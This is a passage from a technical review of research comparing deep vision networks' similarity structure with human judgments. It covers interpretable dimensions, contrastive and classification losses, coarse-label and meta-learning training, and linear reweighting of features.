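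Networks generally captured food and animals well but did poorly on sports-related and royal objects, particularly when trained only on ImageNet. No one kind of network had the best raw scores on every dimension. Image/text models, which learn to match pictures with captions, did well on an animal dimension where ImageNet networks did worst, but they were among the worst on vehicles, where some ImageNet classifiers were the best.

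With a fitted linear transform, image/text models and one very large classifier, trained on about three billion images, now came first on almost every dimension. The image/text models' trouble with vehicles was therefore probably due to weighting, as with greenness in the lizard network. On sports, the same models were far ahead of all the others even after fitting, which suggests that the ImageNet networks had not learned the relevant information in a form that a linear transform could use.

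The rule for splitting the triplets adds the two objects' values on each dimension, whereas the similarity multiplies them, so the rule can pick the wrong dimension. Suppose people keep the lizard (1, 3) and the dog (1, 0) together. Greenness has the larger total, 3 against 2, so the triplet counts as a greenness triplet. But the dog isn't green, so greenness contributes nothing to the dot product. These errors are most likely for dimensions with a few very high values. Choosing the dimension with the largest product would avoid them.

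A second analysis avoids the problem by not using triplets. The researchers used ridge regression, as in an encoding model, to predict the VICE values for each human dimension from a network's features. For most networks, the regression explained more than 70% of the variance in the leading dimensions, but less in dimensions that matter less for human choices. Some of this decline may be statistical, because a dimension that applies to only a handful of objects provides little data for fitting the regression.

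Even after fitting, the image/text models and the large classifier reached only 60% to 61.5% odd-one-out accuracy, compared with about 64% for VICE. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the networks' shortfall because the researchers tested the transforms on objects left out of the fitting, whereas VICE's training data included choices about every object it was tested on.

### Running the same analysis on a network

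An analysis that starts from human dimensions can't reveal dimensions that only a network uses. In *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024) therefore simulated odd-one-out choices for VGG-16. They used the network's last layer before the output to compute vectors for 24,102 photographs of the THINGS objects. In each of 20 million random triplets, they treated the two images with the largest dot product as the most similar pair and the third as the odd one out. VICE reduced these simulated choices to 70 dimensions, compared with 68 for the 4.70 million human choices.

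Twelve people looked at 30 images for each network dimension and wrote up to five labels. Two other raters, who didn't know which dimensions came from people, classified each dimension as visual, semantic, mixed or unclear. They agreed 82% of the time, and a third rater settled the rest. Semantic dimensions dominated in the human data. The network had semantic dimensions too, such as food and technology, but far more of its dimensions were visual ("round", "green", "stringy") or mixed ("green and organic"). Four other networks showed the same visual bias, though it was smaller in CLIP, an image/text model.

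People's reliance on semantic dimensions does not seem to be just a result of being told to attend to the object. Two new groups were given the same 300 triplets, with one told to judge the object and the other to judge the whole image. Their choices agreed as closely as the noise in the data allowed.

Raters also found more of the network's dimensions uninterpretable. Weighted by their values across all images, uninterpretable dimensions accounted for 8.02% of the variance in VGG-16's embedding and 3.83% in the human one. Both shares are small, so most of the mismatch must lie in dimensions that people can interpret.

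The difference also appeared in individual choices. Mahner and colleagues removed one dimension at a time from each VICE model and recorded how much the predicted choice changed, for 10 million triplets. Semantic dimensions mattered most for the human choices, while visual and mixed ones mattered more for VGG-16's. In a sizeable fraction of triplets, the network and people made the same choice on the basis of different dimensions, which still counts as a success in odd-one-out accuracy.

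### Whether the labels are right

People label a dimension by looking at images and guessing what they have in common, but images that share one property usually share others. In *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, Freiesleben (2023) gives the example of a data set where basketballs are the only orange things. A direction in the network's space that seems to stand for basketballs may then stand for orange instead. He also warns of confirmation bias, since people who look for human concepts in a set of images tend to find them.

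Mahner and colleagues tested their labels in three ways. They first fitted a regression from VGG-16's features to the 70 dimensions, which allowed them to compute the dimensions for any new image. It explained at least 75% of the variance in every dimension. They then

- made heatmaps of the parts of a photograph that drive a given dimension,
- had an image generator produce pictures with the highest possible value on that dimension, and
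- edited photographs to change one property at a time, for example by turning a white toilet black, making bottles curvier or replacing the background behind a manhole.

The results mostly matched the labels. The edits are the best evidence of the three because they separate properties that normally occur together, but the paper illustrates them with only a few images for 70 dimensions.

The network's dimensions looked less human when the researchers compared them directly with people's. They paired each human dimension with the network dimension that correlated with it most strongly. The correlation was 0.80 for the best pairs and lower for the rest. They then looked for images on which paired dimensions disagreed. The network's "animal" dimension was very low for some animals and high for cages, mesh and various natural objects. Its "string" dimension included things that were merely thin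 and curvy. The heatmaps and generated images had not revealed these mismatches. A heatmap of a dog can show that the dimension responds to the dog, but nobody would think to make one for a cage without already knowing that the cage scored highly.

The team also checked the raters' division of dimensions into visual and semantic. If a dimension is semantic, a representation of the objects' names learned only from text should predict it well. Predictability from text reliably separated the two kinds, with up to 90% balanced accuracy for the human dimensions, so the raters were not labelling at random. The check supports the claim that networks are more visual than people less well. The team presents it in the main text as confirming the visual bias, but in the appendix describes the semantic bias on this measure as very similar in humans and networks.

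### Dimensions that recur across 162 models

An analysis of five networks can't show which dimensions are typical of vision models and which are accidents of one model's training. Mahner, Lam and colleagues addressed this in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (May 2026), using 162 models and 22,248 THINGS photographs. For each model, they computed a full table of similarities between the photographs instead of simulating choices. They then approximated the table by multiplying a non-negative matrix W, with one row per image and 50 columns, by its transpose. As in SPoSE, this models the similarity of two images as the dot product of their vectors.

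To measure how universal a dimension is, the researchers matched the 50 dimensions of each model one to one with those of every other model. A dimension's score is the squared cosine between it and its match, averaged over the other 161 models and corrected for chance. A score of 1 would mean that every model has the same dimension. The 8,100 scores ranged from practically zero to 0.54. Even repeated runs of the analysis on a single model typically agreed only to about 0.84. Relative to that benchmark, the most universal dimensions recur fairly consistently across models, but far from perfectly.

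Online participants labelled 1,059 of the dimensions after seeing the top 64 images for each. They found 78% of the least universal dimensions uninterpretable, compared with 4% of the most universal, of which 80% were semantic or a mixture of semantic and visual. The share of purely visual dimensions was nearly the same in both groups. This fits the earlier result for VGG-16 if most networks share a core of semantic dimensions and each also has visual and uninterpretable ones of its own.

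The universal dimensions were also closer to human judgments. Models with more universal dimensions predicted odd-one-out choices better (a correlation of 0.76). Within each model, the more universal half of the dimensions predicted these choices with an average accuracy of 42%. The other half averaged 37%, slightly above the 33% expected from guessing.

However, universal dimensions contributed no more to a model's own similarity structure than idiosyncratic ones did. Removing a dimension of either kind worsened the reconstruction of the similarity table by about the same amount. This may partly explain why raw alignment scores are so low, because a network can contain the dimensions it shares with people while its similarities depend just as much on idiosyncratic ones.

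The researchers could not attribute universality to any single design choice, model size or ImageNet accuracy. They suggest that the recurring dimensions reflect the visual world itself. The dimensions may also partly reflect human interests, because people chose the photographs and most of the training tasks, and the study acknowledges that its models are biased towards tasks humans find useful. Further training on human-like similarity judgments made eight of nine models more universal, which is compatible with both explanations.

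### Finding the divergence inside a network

Dimensions describe a network's similarities as a whole. In pruning, researchers find and delete the features in a layer that make its similarities less like human ones, such as greenness in the lizard network. They keep or drop each feature rather than reweighting it, so the result is a list they can inspect.

According to *Enhancing Interpretability using Human Similarity Judgements to Prune Word Embeddings* (2023), Tarigopula and colleagues pruned the last layer before the output in VGG-19 to about 20% of its features or fewer. This markedly improved the prediction of human judgments that were not used to select the features. Most of the layer's features therefore did not help match human judgments, although they may well have been useful for classifying images.

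*Identifying and interpreting non-aligned human conceptual representations using language modeling* (2024) searches step by step for the subset of word features whose cosine similarities have the highest Spearman correlation with human similarities. A category of 15 verbs has only 105 pairs, while each word has 300 features, so the search could easily find a subset that fits by chance. The study therefore leaves out one word at a time, selects features using the rest, and tests them on pairs that include the missing word. Even if the selected features predict these pairs well, they may not be the only subset that does, because the search may keep either of two features that carry much the same information.

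Truong and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Human Comparisons using Alignment-Importance Heatmaps*, use a similar idea to show which regions of an image matter for alignment. They start with a layer of 512 feature maps, which are grids recording how strongly the network responds to some pattern at each place in the image. They score each map by its importance to the correlation with human judgments and set negative scores to zero. Averaging the maps with these scores as weights gives the heatmap. It can highlight a dog's head instead of the grass, for instance, but it can't show whether the outline of the head or the texture of the fur made the difference. Mahner and colleagues' edited photographs are better suited to separating such features.

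### Whether a matching dimension is a human concept

Freiesleben sets two conditions for saying that part of a model represents a concept. The part must become active for instances of the concept, and removing or changing it must remove or change the concept's role in the model's predictions. He mainly argues against the claim that single units represent concepts, noting that removing units that supposedly detected a class reduced performance on that class by only about 8% on average. His two conditions also apply to the dimensions discussed here, but his criticism of single units doesn't apply directly because these dimensions draw on a whole layer.

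VGG-16's animal dimension only partly meets the first condition, because it misses some animals and includes cages. Nobody has shown that it meets the second. Mahner and colleagues removed dimensions from the VICE model of the network's choices, not from VGG-16 itself. A proper test would remove the corresponding pattern of activity from the network's layer and check whether the network became worse at recognizing animals in particular.

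Freiesleben also discusses Boge's proposal that networks develop "functional concept proxies", which play the role of a concept in certain contexts but lack its meaning and its relations to other concepts. The animal dimension fits this description well. It functions like the concept "animal" in most triplets, and an alignment score based on ordinary photographs will seldom reveal the difference.

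The dimensions found in human choices raise a similar doubt. They summarize the pooled answers of thousands of people, and perhaps no individual thinks in terms of any of them. Freiesleben counts something as a human concept if at least one person uses it and can communicate about it. Most of the human dimensions plausibly meet this definition, since people can name them. But the raters found five of the 68 unclear, even though all 68 came from human choices. So a network dimension that nobody can name could still correspond to something people use when they judge similarity.

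## Explaining the gap through training objectives and data

Interpretable dimensions show how a network's similarities differ from people's, but not why training produces the difference. Training adjusts a network to reduce a penalty called the loss, and the usual losses contain no term for how similar two kinds of thing are. One explanation of the gap is that these losses determine the arrangement of close neighbours but mostly do not constrain the arrangement of broad categories.

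### Local and global structure

A network's representations have local structure, such as which dog breeds lie near each other, and global structure, such as whether dogs lie nearer to fish than to furniture. A network can get one right without the other. Suppose it places beagles beside basset hounds, cod beside haddock and sofas beside armchairs, but puts the dogs nearer to the furniture than to the fish. Given a beagle, a basset hound and a cod, it correctly picks the cod as the odd one out. Given a beagle, a cod and a sofa, it picks the cod again, whereas most people would presumably pick the sofa.

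An image classifier with this arrangement can still be highly accurate. Its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct class. If a photograph of a beagle gets a probability of 0.9 for "beagle", the loss is 0.105, whether the other 0.1 goes to "cod" or to "sofa". The classes have to be separable, but arranging them sensibly does not lower the loss.

Contrastive learning uses no classes. The network learns to pick out a matching pair from a batch, the set of examples it processes together. The pair may be two crops of one photograph or, in image/text models such as CLIP, an image and its caption. For one image, the loss is

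L = −log [exp(s⁺/τ) / (exp(s⁺/τ) + Σ exp(sⱼ/τ))],

where s⁺ is the cosine similarity of the matching pair, each sⱼ is the image's similarity to a non-matching item, and τ is a constant called the temperature. A low temperature exaggerates differences in similarity.

Suppose the temperature is 0.07, the matching pair has a similarity of 0.8, and the batch contains one distant item at 0.1. The two exponentials are about 91,900 and 4.2, so the loss is about 0.000045. Moving the distant item to −0.1 lowers the loss to about 0.000003, a reduction of about 0.00004. If the other item is instead a close rival at 0.7, moving it by the same amount, to 0.5, lowers the loss from 0.215 to 0.014, a reduction about 4,700 times as large. The loss therefore rewards separating a beagle from a basset hound much more than adjusting the beagle's distance from a sofa.

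But distant items still affect the contrastive loss of large image/text models, because these models train on batches of tens of thousands of items and the small contributions add up. With 30,000 distant items at a similarity of 0.1, the sum of their exponentials is about 125,000, which exceeds the matching pair's 91,900, and the loss is 0.86. Moving them all to −0.1 reduces the loss to 0.08.

A narrower version of the argument still holds. Suppose the image is a beagle and the 30,000 items include 3,000 fish and 3,000 pieces of furniture. Moving all the fish from a similarity of 0.1 to −0.1 lowers the loss from 0.86 to 0.80, but moving all the furniture instead lowers it by exactly as much, because the sum depends only on the similarity values, not on which items have them. Large batches therefore do affect how widely distant items are spread, but the loss doesn't favour putting the fish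 nearer to the beagle than the furniture.

The same symmetry applies to close rivals, so the loss doesn't determine their order either. But it penalizes confusing them strongly enough that the network has to encode the details that distinguish them. The calculation also assumes that each item can move freely. In a real network, all images pass through the same features, so things with eyes and fur tend to end up close together even if the loss doesn't require it. Captions may add a further constraint, because people write similar sentences about related things.

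We should therefore expect standard training to produce weak global structure rather than none. This fits Peterson and colleagues' first comparison, where the network's tree lacked much of the upper structure of the human tree.

### Objectives, architectures and the size of the network

If the objective matters this much, changing it should affect alignment more than changing the network's design. Muttenthaler and colleagues tested this in *Human Alignment of Neural Network Representations* on networks available by 2022. They first compared the networks' raw odd-one-out accuracy on THINGS with their ImageNet classification accuracy. The correlation was only 0.099, so better classifiers were hardly any better at matching human choices.

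This was not because triplets are a poor test of classifiers. The researchers also built a triplet task from the broad classes of CIFAR-100, a standard image collection, without using human choices, and accuracy on it correlated highly with ImageNet accuracy. Better classifiers evidently grouped images more faithfully by those classes, but people seem to use something else as well.

Pretrained networks usually differ in many ways at once, so comparisons that hold most of the training recipe fixed are more informative. ResNet-50 networks trained with different objectives differed substantially in alignment. Alignment was similar across architectures trained with the ordinary classification loss, even though their ImageNet accuracies varied considerably. The number of parameters showed no relationship with alignment either. The pattern was the same on the two data sets in which people arranged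 images on a screen.

Among models trained without labels, those with contrastive losses (SimCLR and MoCo-v2) matched human choices better than Barlow Twins, SwAV and VICReg, which learn from matching views without contrasting them with non-matching ones. The contrastive models had lower ImageNet accuracy, however. Their closer match to human choices supports the calculation above, in which distant items affect the loss as a group. Pushing non-matching images apart seems to improve the overall arrangement somewhat, even though the loss treats all of them as equally wrong.

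A fitted linear transform reduced the differences between objectives. Part of an objective's effect must therefore come from how heavily the network weights its features, as with greenness in the lizard network, rather than from which features it learns. After fitting, the correlation between alignment and ImageNet accuracy rose only to 0.222, and larger networks and better-performing architectures still showed no advantage.

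### More data and more natural data

Training data affected alignment more than network size did. After the transform, image/text models and the classifier trained on about three billion images were better aligned than the ImageNet networks on all three data sets. Their lead was less consistent before the transform. But the image/text models had similar alignment even though their training sets ranged from 400 million to 6.6 billion images. Muttenthaler and colleagues therefore doubted that more data of the same kind would close the gap, and suggested adding other forms of supervision.

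Instead of collecting more images, researchers can choose more suitable ones. EcoSet is a collection of natural images designed partly to bring networks closer to human perception. The three EcoSet networks in the comparison were less aligned with human similarity judgments than ImageNet networks, and the linear transform improved them less than it improved ImageNet networks of the same architecture. This shows that a plausible choice of images can fail to improve human-like similarity, but three networks are too few to rule out that matching training images to human experience could help.

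### Whether large models converge

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Huh and colleagues were more optimistic about scale. They proposed that as networks become more capable, their representations converge, even when trained on different kinds of data, because they all model the same underlying reality. If that reality also shapes human representations, one might expect the networks' representations to become more like ours.

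Huh and colleagues mainly measured how often two networks assign the same nearest neighbours to an item. This captures local structure, so the networks' global structures could still differ. Networks could also agree with each other without agreeing with people, since networks trained on similar data for similar tasks may differ from human judgment in the same ways.

Mahner, Lam and colleagues found dimensions that recur across 162 vision models, which supports a weaker form of convergence. But they could not attribute the recurrence to model size.

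Demircan, Binz and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-learning as a principle for human-like visual representations*, summarize the literature as showing that large architectures and diverse data typically improve alignment. The comparison of older networks suggests that data matters more than size. The two 2026 experiments described below are harder to reconcile with the idea that networks converge on human representations. In one, a small network trained on eight classes had a higher raw alignment score than much larger recent models. In the other, reweighting the features of four such models brought them closer to human judgments.

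### The contribution of language

Captions describe things in terms people care about, so they could supply the global structure that images alone constrain only weakly. The older comparison gives this idea mixed support. After fitting, the classifier trained on three billion images did about as well as the image/text models, even though it did not learn from captions. Captions are therefore not necessary for that level of alignment, although a classifier's labels also reflect human categories.

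More recent models can rate the similarity of two images directly. Sanders and colleagues tested GPT-4o and several other vision-language models, which take images and text as input and answer in text, on their photographs of rocks from 30 geological categories. They averaged the ratings for each pair of categories and correlated these averages with averaged human ratings. Vision-language models had the highest correlations, followed by the image encoders of CLIP-style models, then classifiers trained on images alone. Larger models usually did better, with notable exceptions.

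The difference was clearest for colour. On eight-dimensional maps fitted to human ratings as before, the correlation for red–green hue was 0.75 for the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-72B, 0.09 for a CLIP-style encoder and 0.01 for ResNet-50. All three did well on lightness. A low correlation here doesn't prove that a model lacks the information, since GPT-4o's correlation for hue improved in a larger map.

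The maps also predicted how people classify rocks. In a separate experiment, participants had learned to sort 120 rocks into ten categories. The researchers used a standard psychological model in which a rock tends to go to the category whose known members it most resembles, and resemblance falls with distance on the map. Maps from GPT-4o and Llama 4 predicted participants' answers better than a map built from human similarity ratings, probably because the models' ratings were less noisy. Most pairs had received only one or two human ratings.

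It is too early to credit language with all of this, because the models also differed in size, training data and how the researchers measured similarity. The vision-language models saw two pictures together and answered a question about visual similarity, much as the human raters did. For the other networks, the researchers measured distances between vectors.

Du and colleagues (2025) collected 4.7 million odd-one-out choices about the THINGS objects from language models, including text-only ones, and found that the dimensions derived from them grouped objects much as people do. Much of the global structure of human concepts can evidently be learned from text. But an object's name identifies its broad category, which is enough to decide most THINGS triplets. A text-only model also can't judge how a particular photograph looks.

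### Monkeys and image-only networks

Monkeys have a visual system much like ours but no language, so they can help separate what vision supplies from what language and culture add. In *A battery of image classification challenges reveals shared and distinct object categorization* (2026), Han Zhang, Gouki Okazawa and colleagues trained three macaques to sort images into two categories by a hidden rule. The animals received feedback on the training images, then sorted images they had never seen. Several rules can fit the same training images, so the new ones help show which rule an animal learned. Wang's commentary on the study, *How monkeys carve up the visual world* (2026), gives the example of a flamingo in one group and a tuna in the other. A learner who inferred "bird or fish" will put a penguin with the flamingo, while one who inferred "flies or swims" will put it with the tuna.

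Over about 315,000 trials, the monkeys learned common categories within two or three days and applied them to new images, including kinds of object they had not seen in training. In control tests, they did not appear to be memorizing pictures or relying on a single cue such as colour or fur. They also generalized distinctions such as those between indoor and outdoor scenes and between large and small objects. When the researchers assigned images or objects to the two groups at random, the monkeys learned more slowly and generalized poorly. They also failed to generalize a distinction between Eastern and Western cultural objects, which people handled well.

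Across all the tasks, the monkeys behaved most like networks trained on images alone, while humans behaved more like networks trained to match images with text. This fits the idea that language contributes something to human categories that ordinary image training doesn't provide. However, the people also had lifelong contact with human culture, so the experiment can't separate the effect of language from that of culture. The monkeys' successes are just as relevant to global structure, because they show that a primate can learn several very broad distinctions without language.

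The study is still an unrevised preprint, published with reviews. One reviewer found it unclear whether monkeys and people apply the same rules, and how far the monkeys' training performance reflects repeated reinforcement of particular images. The researchers plan to check whether images that monkeys consistently get wrong also slow people down, and to run networks on the arbitrary-rule task. The comparison would be more convincing if image-only networks failed on the same rules as the monkeys.

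### Training on eight broad classes

If ordinary training only loosely constrains global structure, one remedy is to train networks to classify images into broad categories. Mehta and Bonner (2026) did this without human similarity judgments. They kept ImageNet's photographs but replaced its 1,000 labels with 2 to 64 coarse ones.

The labels come from a pretrained source network. The researchers passed 1.26 million photographs through it, scaled each resulting vector to length 1, and found the principal components of the vectors, which are directions at right angles to one another, ordered by how much the vectors vary along them. Splitting the photographs at the median of the first component gives two classes of equal size. Splitting at the median of the second component as well gives four classes, and adding the third gives eight.

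An image's label records which side of each median the image falls on. If 1 means above and 0 means below, an image with the pattern 1, 0, 1 belongs to class 4 + 0 + 1 = 5, in a numbering from 0 to 7. With CLIP as the source network, the first component separates natural objects from manufactured ones, and the second runs from large cats to fruit on branches. The eight resulting classes are very mixed, and each contains between about 94,000 and 221,000 photographs.

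Mehta and Bonner then trained new networks from random starting values to predict these labels. The main design resembled AlexNet, an early deep network, and had five convolutional layers and two further layers before the output. For comparison, they trained the same design on the same photographs with the original 1,000 labels. They repeated each condition three times from different starting values.

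The researchers scored the networks using representational similarity analysis on raw representations. The human similarity table came from a 66-dimensional description of the 4.70 million THINGS choices. Networks trained on eight classes substantially outscored the 1,000-class network. The eight-class network trained with labels from CLIP also outscored every pretrained model in the comparison, including CLIP and DINOv3, a large network trained on images without labels. The researchers tested the advantage over 1,000-class training for statistical significance, but not the lead over the pretrained models.

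The advantage over 1,000-class training also held for ResNet-50, ConvNeXt and a vision transformer, not just for a small, older design. Networks trained on coarse labels for only 10,000 photographs outscored a 1,000-class network trained on about a million. However, those labels came from components computed over the whole collection, so the networks benefited indirectly from the other photographs.

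The content of coarse classes matters as well as their number. Networks trained on Mehta and Bonner's pixel-based classes matched high-level visual cortex less well than an untrained network did. Labels from WordNet, a dictionary that arranges nouns in a hierarchy, gave better results. When each ImageNet category was replaced with a broader one from higher up the hierarchy, networks trained on ten or more classes matched human similarity judgments better than the 1,000-class network did, but those trained on four or fewer did not.

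### Whether the labels carry CLIP's knowledge

An eight-class label contains at most three bits, so a network can't learn much about CLIP from any single label. But CLIP's training on images and text determined the boundaries between the classes, and a million labels can convey those boundaries very precisely. The study notes that the three-bit limit applies to each label, not to the knowledge used to divide the images. The new network learned human-relevant categories that CLIP had already found, so its similarity to humans is less surprising.

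The controls show that labels need not come from CLIP to beat 1,000-class training. Labels derived from AlexNet, which was trained only on ImageNet, also worked, as did eight or more classes derived from DINOv3, which was trained without labels or captions. The researchers also made eight classes by hand from three distinctions: natural or manufactured, small enough to hold or larger, and indoor or outdoor. A language model assigned each ImageNet category to one of these classes, and people checked the results. The network trained on these classes matched human similarity better than the 1,000-class network, but slightly less well than the network trained on CLIP's labels.

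The hand-made and WordNet labels avoid pretrained image networks, but they contain human knowledge more obviously. The DINOv3 result is better evidence that the broad divisions can come from images alone, although people still chose the photographs. The network reported to outperform all the pretrained models used CLIP-derived labels, and the controls do not show how much of its lead depends on CLIP.

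### What the coarse-trained networks gain

The measure favours networks that separate broad categories strongly. The final score used 1,484 concepts, which make about 1.1 million pairs, and most pairs combine concepts from different categories. A network that pushes animals, food and vehicles far apart will get many of these pairs roughly right, even if it captures little of how animals resemble one another.

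The study reports that the eight-class network was better for 82% of individual concepts and, on average, in all ten categories. These results are a weak test of finer distinctions because each concept's score reflects its similarity to all the other concepts, not only those in its own category. Whether the network places a wolf nearer to a fox than to a sheep would have very little effect on the score. Mehta and Bonner accept that fine-grained recognition needs more than a handful of broad classes and suggest training on coarse categories first and finer ones later.

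They did not fit a linear transform to human similarity judgments, so nobody knows whether the coarse-trained networks would still lead after fitting. The closest evidence comes from encoding models of brain scans, which reweight features by regression. In these models, networks trained on as few as eight coarse classes came close to the 1,000-class network, and those trained with 32 matched it but did not surpass it, which is still impressive for so little supervision. Fitting also shrank the differences between objectives in the older comparison, so much of the coarse-trained networks' advantage on human similarity may disappear too.

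Coarse training does more than discard minor principal components. When the researchers reduced the 1,000-class network's vectors to their first few components, the eight-class network was still better aligned from three components onwards. But this check did not fit the components' weights to human judgments, which could favour directions that vary little. The eight-class network might even fall behind after fitting if it has lost finer distinctions, like the earlier toy network that recorded animacy but not greenness.

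### Learning to learn new categories

Demircan and colleagues start from a different idea, that existing objectives don't train networks to switch easily between tasks. People may need to sort apples by colour one moment and by whether they are food the next, so a representation that makes such changes easy might come to resemble theirs. Meta-learning trains a system to learn new tasks quickly instead of training it on one fixed task.

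This approach needs thousands of meaningful tasks. To create them, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses another network's vectors through a much larger set of units, only a few of which are active for any image. They applied it to a late layer of a CLIP model, with 64 active units per image. Many units respond to recognizable concepts, such as fabric items or small animals. Each unit defines a task in which images that activate it are positive examples, and higher activity marks a stronger example. After removing units that were too rarely active, the researchers had 7,251 training tasks.

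Training proceeds in episodes of 120 images, about half of them positive examples of one randomly chosen task. If the task is "fabric items", the system receives the first image and has to predict whether it belongs, without knowing the rule. With each later image, it also receives the correct answer for the previous one. A good system starts by guessing and improves as the answers accumulate. The next episode uses another task, so memorizing one rule helps little.

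The system has three parts:

- a pretrained image encoder, which stays unchanged,
- a learned matrix that transforms the encoder's vectors, and
- a small transformer, a network that processes the sequence and makes the predictions.

After training, the researchers discarded the transformer and kept the matrix. They could then compare each image's original vector with its transformed one, without a sequence or feedback. They did this for four encoders: SigLIP2, CLIP, DINOv3 and MAE, which is trained to fill in masked parts of images.

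To predict human odd-one-out choices, they converted cosine similarities into probabilities with a softmax whose temperature they fitted to each participant. They reported McFadden's R², which is 1 minus the ratio of the model's average penalty to the penalty for guessing. With three images, the penalty for guessing is log 3, or about 1.10. A model with an average penalty of 0.88 would therefore score 0.2.

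The transformed vectors predicted the THINGS choices better for all four encoders. They also did better on Levels, a set of triplets that includes both broad and fine distinctions, except that CLIP showed no clear gain when all three images came from the same class. In all the other comparisons, the estimated probability that the transformed vectors were the better model exceeded 0.99. These probabilities don't measure how large the improvement was.

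Two further tests used experiments in which people learned a hidden rule by trial and error. The researchers gave a simple statistical learner the same images and feedback as each participant and used it to predict that participant's next choice. Transformed vectors improved the predictions for all four encoders when people sorted objects into two categories. When people chose the more rewarding of two objects, transformed vectors improved the predictions for DINOv3 and MAE but made no meaningful difference for SigLIP2 or CLIP.

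### What produces the improvement

Training on thousands of meaningful tasks might help even without meta-learning, so Demircan and colleagues trained a multitask model on the same tasks as a control. It also learned a shared matrix, but it had separate output weights for each task and never had to infer which task it was doing. It predicted people's behaviour less well than the meta-learned model in most comparisons.

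This may be because the multitask model's separate output weights can compensate for almost any weighting of the shared features, as a classifier's last layer can. The meta-learning system uses the same transformer for every task, including tasks it has just encountered, so it benefits more from a convenient common arrangement. The study also found that the transformer learned more accurately within an episode with the matrix than without it.

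The choice of tasks mattered too. Individual numbers in CLIP's vectors usually mix several concepts, and tasks based on them led to less human-like similarities than tasks based on the autoencoder's units. Tasks from an earlier layer, which concerned textures, repeated patterns and parts of objects, also led to less human-like similarities. The researchers conclude that the tasks should be high-level and cleanly separated. But these alternatives had only 768 and 499 training tasks, compared with 7,251 in the main version, so some of the difference may be due to less variety.

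All the main tasks came from CLIP, which raises the same question as CLIP's coarse labels. DINOv3 and MAE may have improved because their matrices learned from the tasks which distinctions CLIP makes. That can't be the whole explanation, because CLIP's own vectors also improved, and the multitask model had access to the same tasks. The study acknowledges that its tasks are limited to concepts CLIP can represent. Tasks from a source with no exposure to language might not have worked as well.

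Because the transform is linear, it can only improve alignment by weighting and combining existing features differently. It separated organic from inorganic things more sharply, as in human judgments, and also made individual object categories more distinct. The raw scores of the coarse-trained networks can't show whether those networks also strengthened broad categories without blurring finer ones.

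In scans of three people, ridge regression predicted activity in high-level visual areas better from the transformed vectors than from the originals. Ridge regression favours features that already vary a lot, so this gain also suggests that meta-learning made features relevant to the brain more prominent rather than creating them. Because the encoders stayed fixed, the experiment doesn't test whether meta-learning from the start would have produced different features.

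## Adjusting a trained network with a linear transform

Demircan and colleagues learned their matrix from artificial tasks. An older and more direct approach is to fit such a matrix to human similarity judgments, which takes far less computation than retraining a network. But a matrix flexible enough to match the judgments can also memorize them, or erase distinctions they don't cover.

### One weight per feature

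The simplest linear transform stretches or shrinks each feature separately. In their 2016 study of animal photographs, Peterson and colleagues gave each feature k a weight wₖ and modelled the similarity of images i and j as

sᵢⱼ = Σₖ wₖ fᵢₖ fⱼₖ,

where fᵢₖ is the value of feature k for image i. With every weight equal to 1, this is the ordinary dot product. The toy lizard network needed only a small weight on greenness.

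Peterson and colleagues found the weights by regression, predicting the human rating of each pair of images from the products fᵢₖ fⱼₖ. VGG16 has 4,096 features and the photographs make 7,140 pairs, so an unregularized regression would fit a lot of noise. They therefore used ridge regression, which penalizes large weights. They then divided the pairs into six parts and predicted the ratings in each part with weights fitted to the other five.

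Reweighting raised the share of variance explained from 43% to 84% for VGG16, from 35% to 72% for GoogLeNet and from 32% to 69% for CaffeNet. To test whether the method could produce a good fit from any large set of numbers, the researchers randomly swapped features between images or scrambled the values within each image. These shuffled features explained less than 1% of the variance after reweighting, and hand-designed features explained only 9%.

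Reweighted similarities also predicted which categories people find easy to learn. In the follow-up study, Peterson and colleagues divided new photographs into two, three or four groups, using either the raw or the reweighted similarities. Participants then learned the groups by trial and error, and did better with those based on the reweighted similarities. With hand-designed features, reweighting made the groups harder to learn.

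The 2016 study also gave an early sign that reweighting can worsen classification. A classifier for 19 kinds of animal scored 0.94 with VGG16's original features but 0.89 with the reweighted ones. Some features that distinguish species apparently matter little to people's similarity ratings.

### Testing on new images

The 84% for animals was measured on held-out pairs of photographs, but the individual photographs also appeared in the fitting data. The follow-up study added a stricter test in which no image appeared in both the fitting and the test data. The variance explained fell from 84% to 74% for animals and from 67% to 35% for furniture. The raw features had already explained 19% for furniture, so about two-thirds of the apparent gain there disappeared.

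Weights fitted to one kind of object also transferred badly to another. Those fitted to animals explained 2% of the variance for furniture, much less than the raw features did. Animal photographs provide no information about how to weight a feature that varies only among chairs and tables. Fitting all six image sets together worked better, raising the variance explained from 30% to 60%.

Peterson and colleagues also report that weights fitted to any five sets predicted the sixth, explaining 53% to 63% of the variance. These figures look too high. The 63% for fruits is higher than the 53% from weights fitted to fruits themselves, and the less predictable a set was, the higher its score. One would expect this if the figures described the five sets used for fitting rather than the one left out.

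### From weights to a full matrix

In *Transforming Neural Network Visual Representations to Predict Human Judgments of Similarity*, Attarian, Roads and Mozer (2020) objected that reweighting depends on how a network happens to divide information among its features. If we rotate the lizard network's space by 45 degrees, both features mix animacy and greenness equally, and no pair of weights can reduce the influence of greenness without reducing the influence of animacy just as much. A full matrix can, because it can undo the rotation first. Attarian and colleagues call a network's choice of features completely arbitrary, since its output layer could compensate for any rotation. That is probably too strong, because Bau and colleagues found far fewer interpretable units after a random rotation. Still, nothing guarantees that the features match the properties people use.

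They tested the idea on 208 photographs of birds from 16 species. In each of 112,784 comparisons, a person chose which of two reference images was more similar to a query image. Guessing would predict 50% of these choices. VGG16's raw vectors predicted 67.8%, Peterson's method 78.0%, and the best full matrix 90.3%.

The best matrix also allowed the similarity of A to B to differ from that of B to A. People's judgments can be asymmetric too. For example, someone might find North Korea more like China than China is like North Korea. Points in space can't represent this asymmetry, so the 90.3% model predicts choices without giving each image a single new position. A symmetric matrix does give each image a single new position, and it scored somewhat lower but still beat separate weights.

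The largest matrix had about 185 adjustable values for every comparison used in fitting. Attarian and colleagues expected severe overfitting, but accuracy on held-out comparisons did not fall as the matrix grew. However, each photograph appears in about 1,600 comparisons on average. The 208 photographs are represented by vectors of 4,096 numbers, which will normally be linearly independent, so some matrix can move them to any 208 positions. A matrix could therefore predict new comparisons well by learning where to put these particular birds. When the researchers held out whole images and kept the amount of training data about the same, all the methods lost accuracy, though their ranking did not change.

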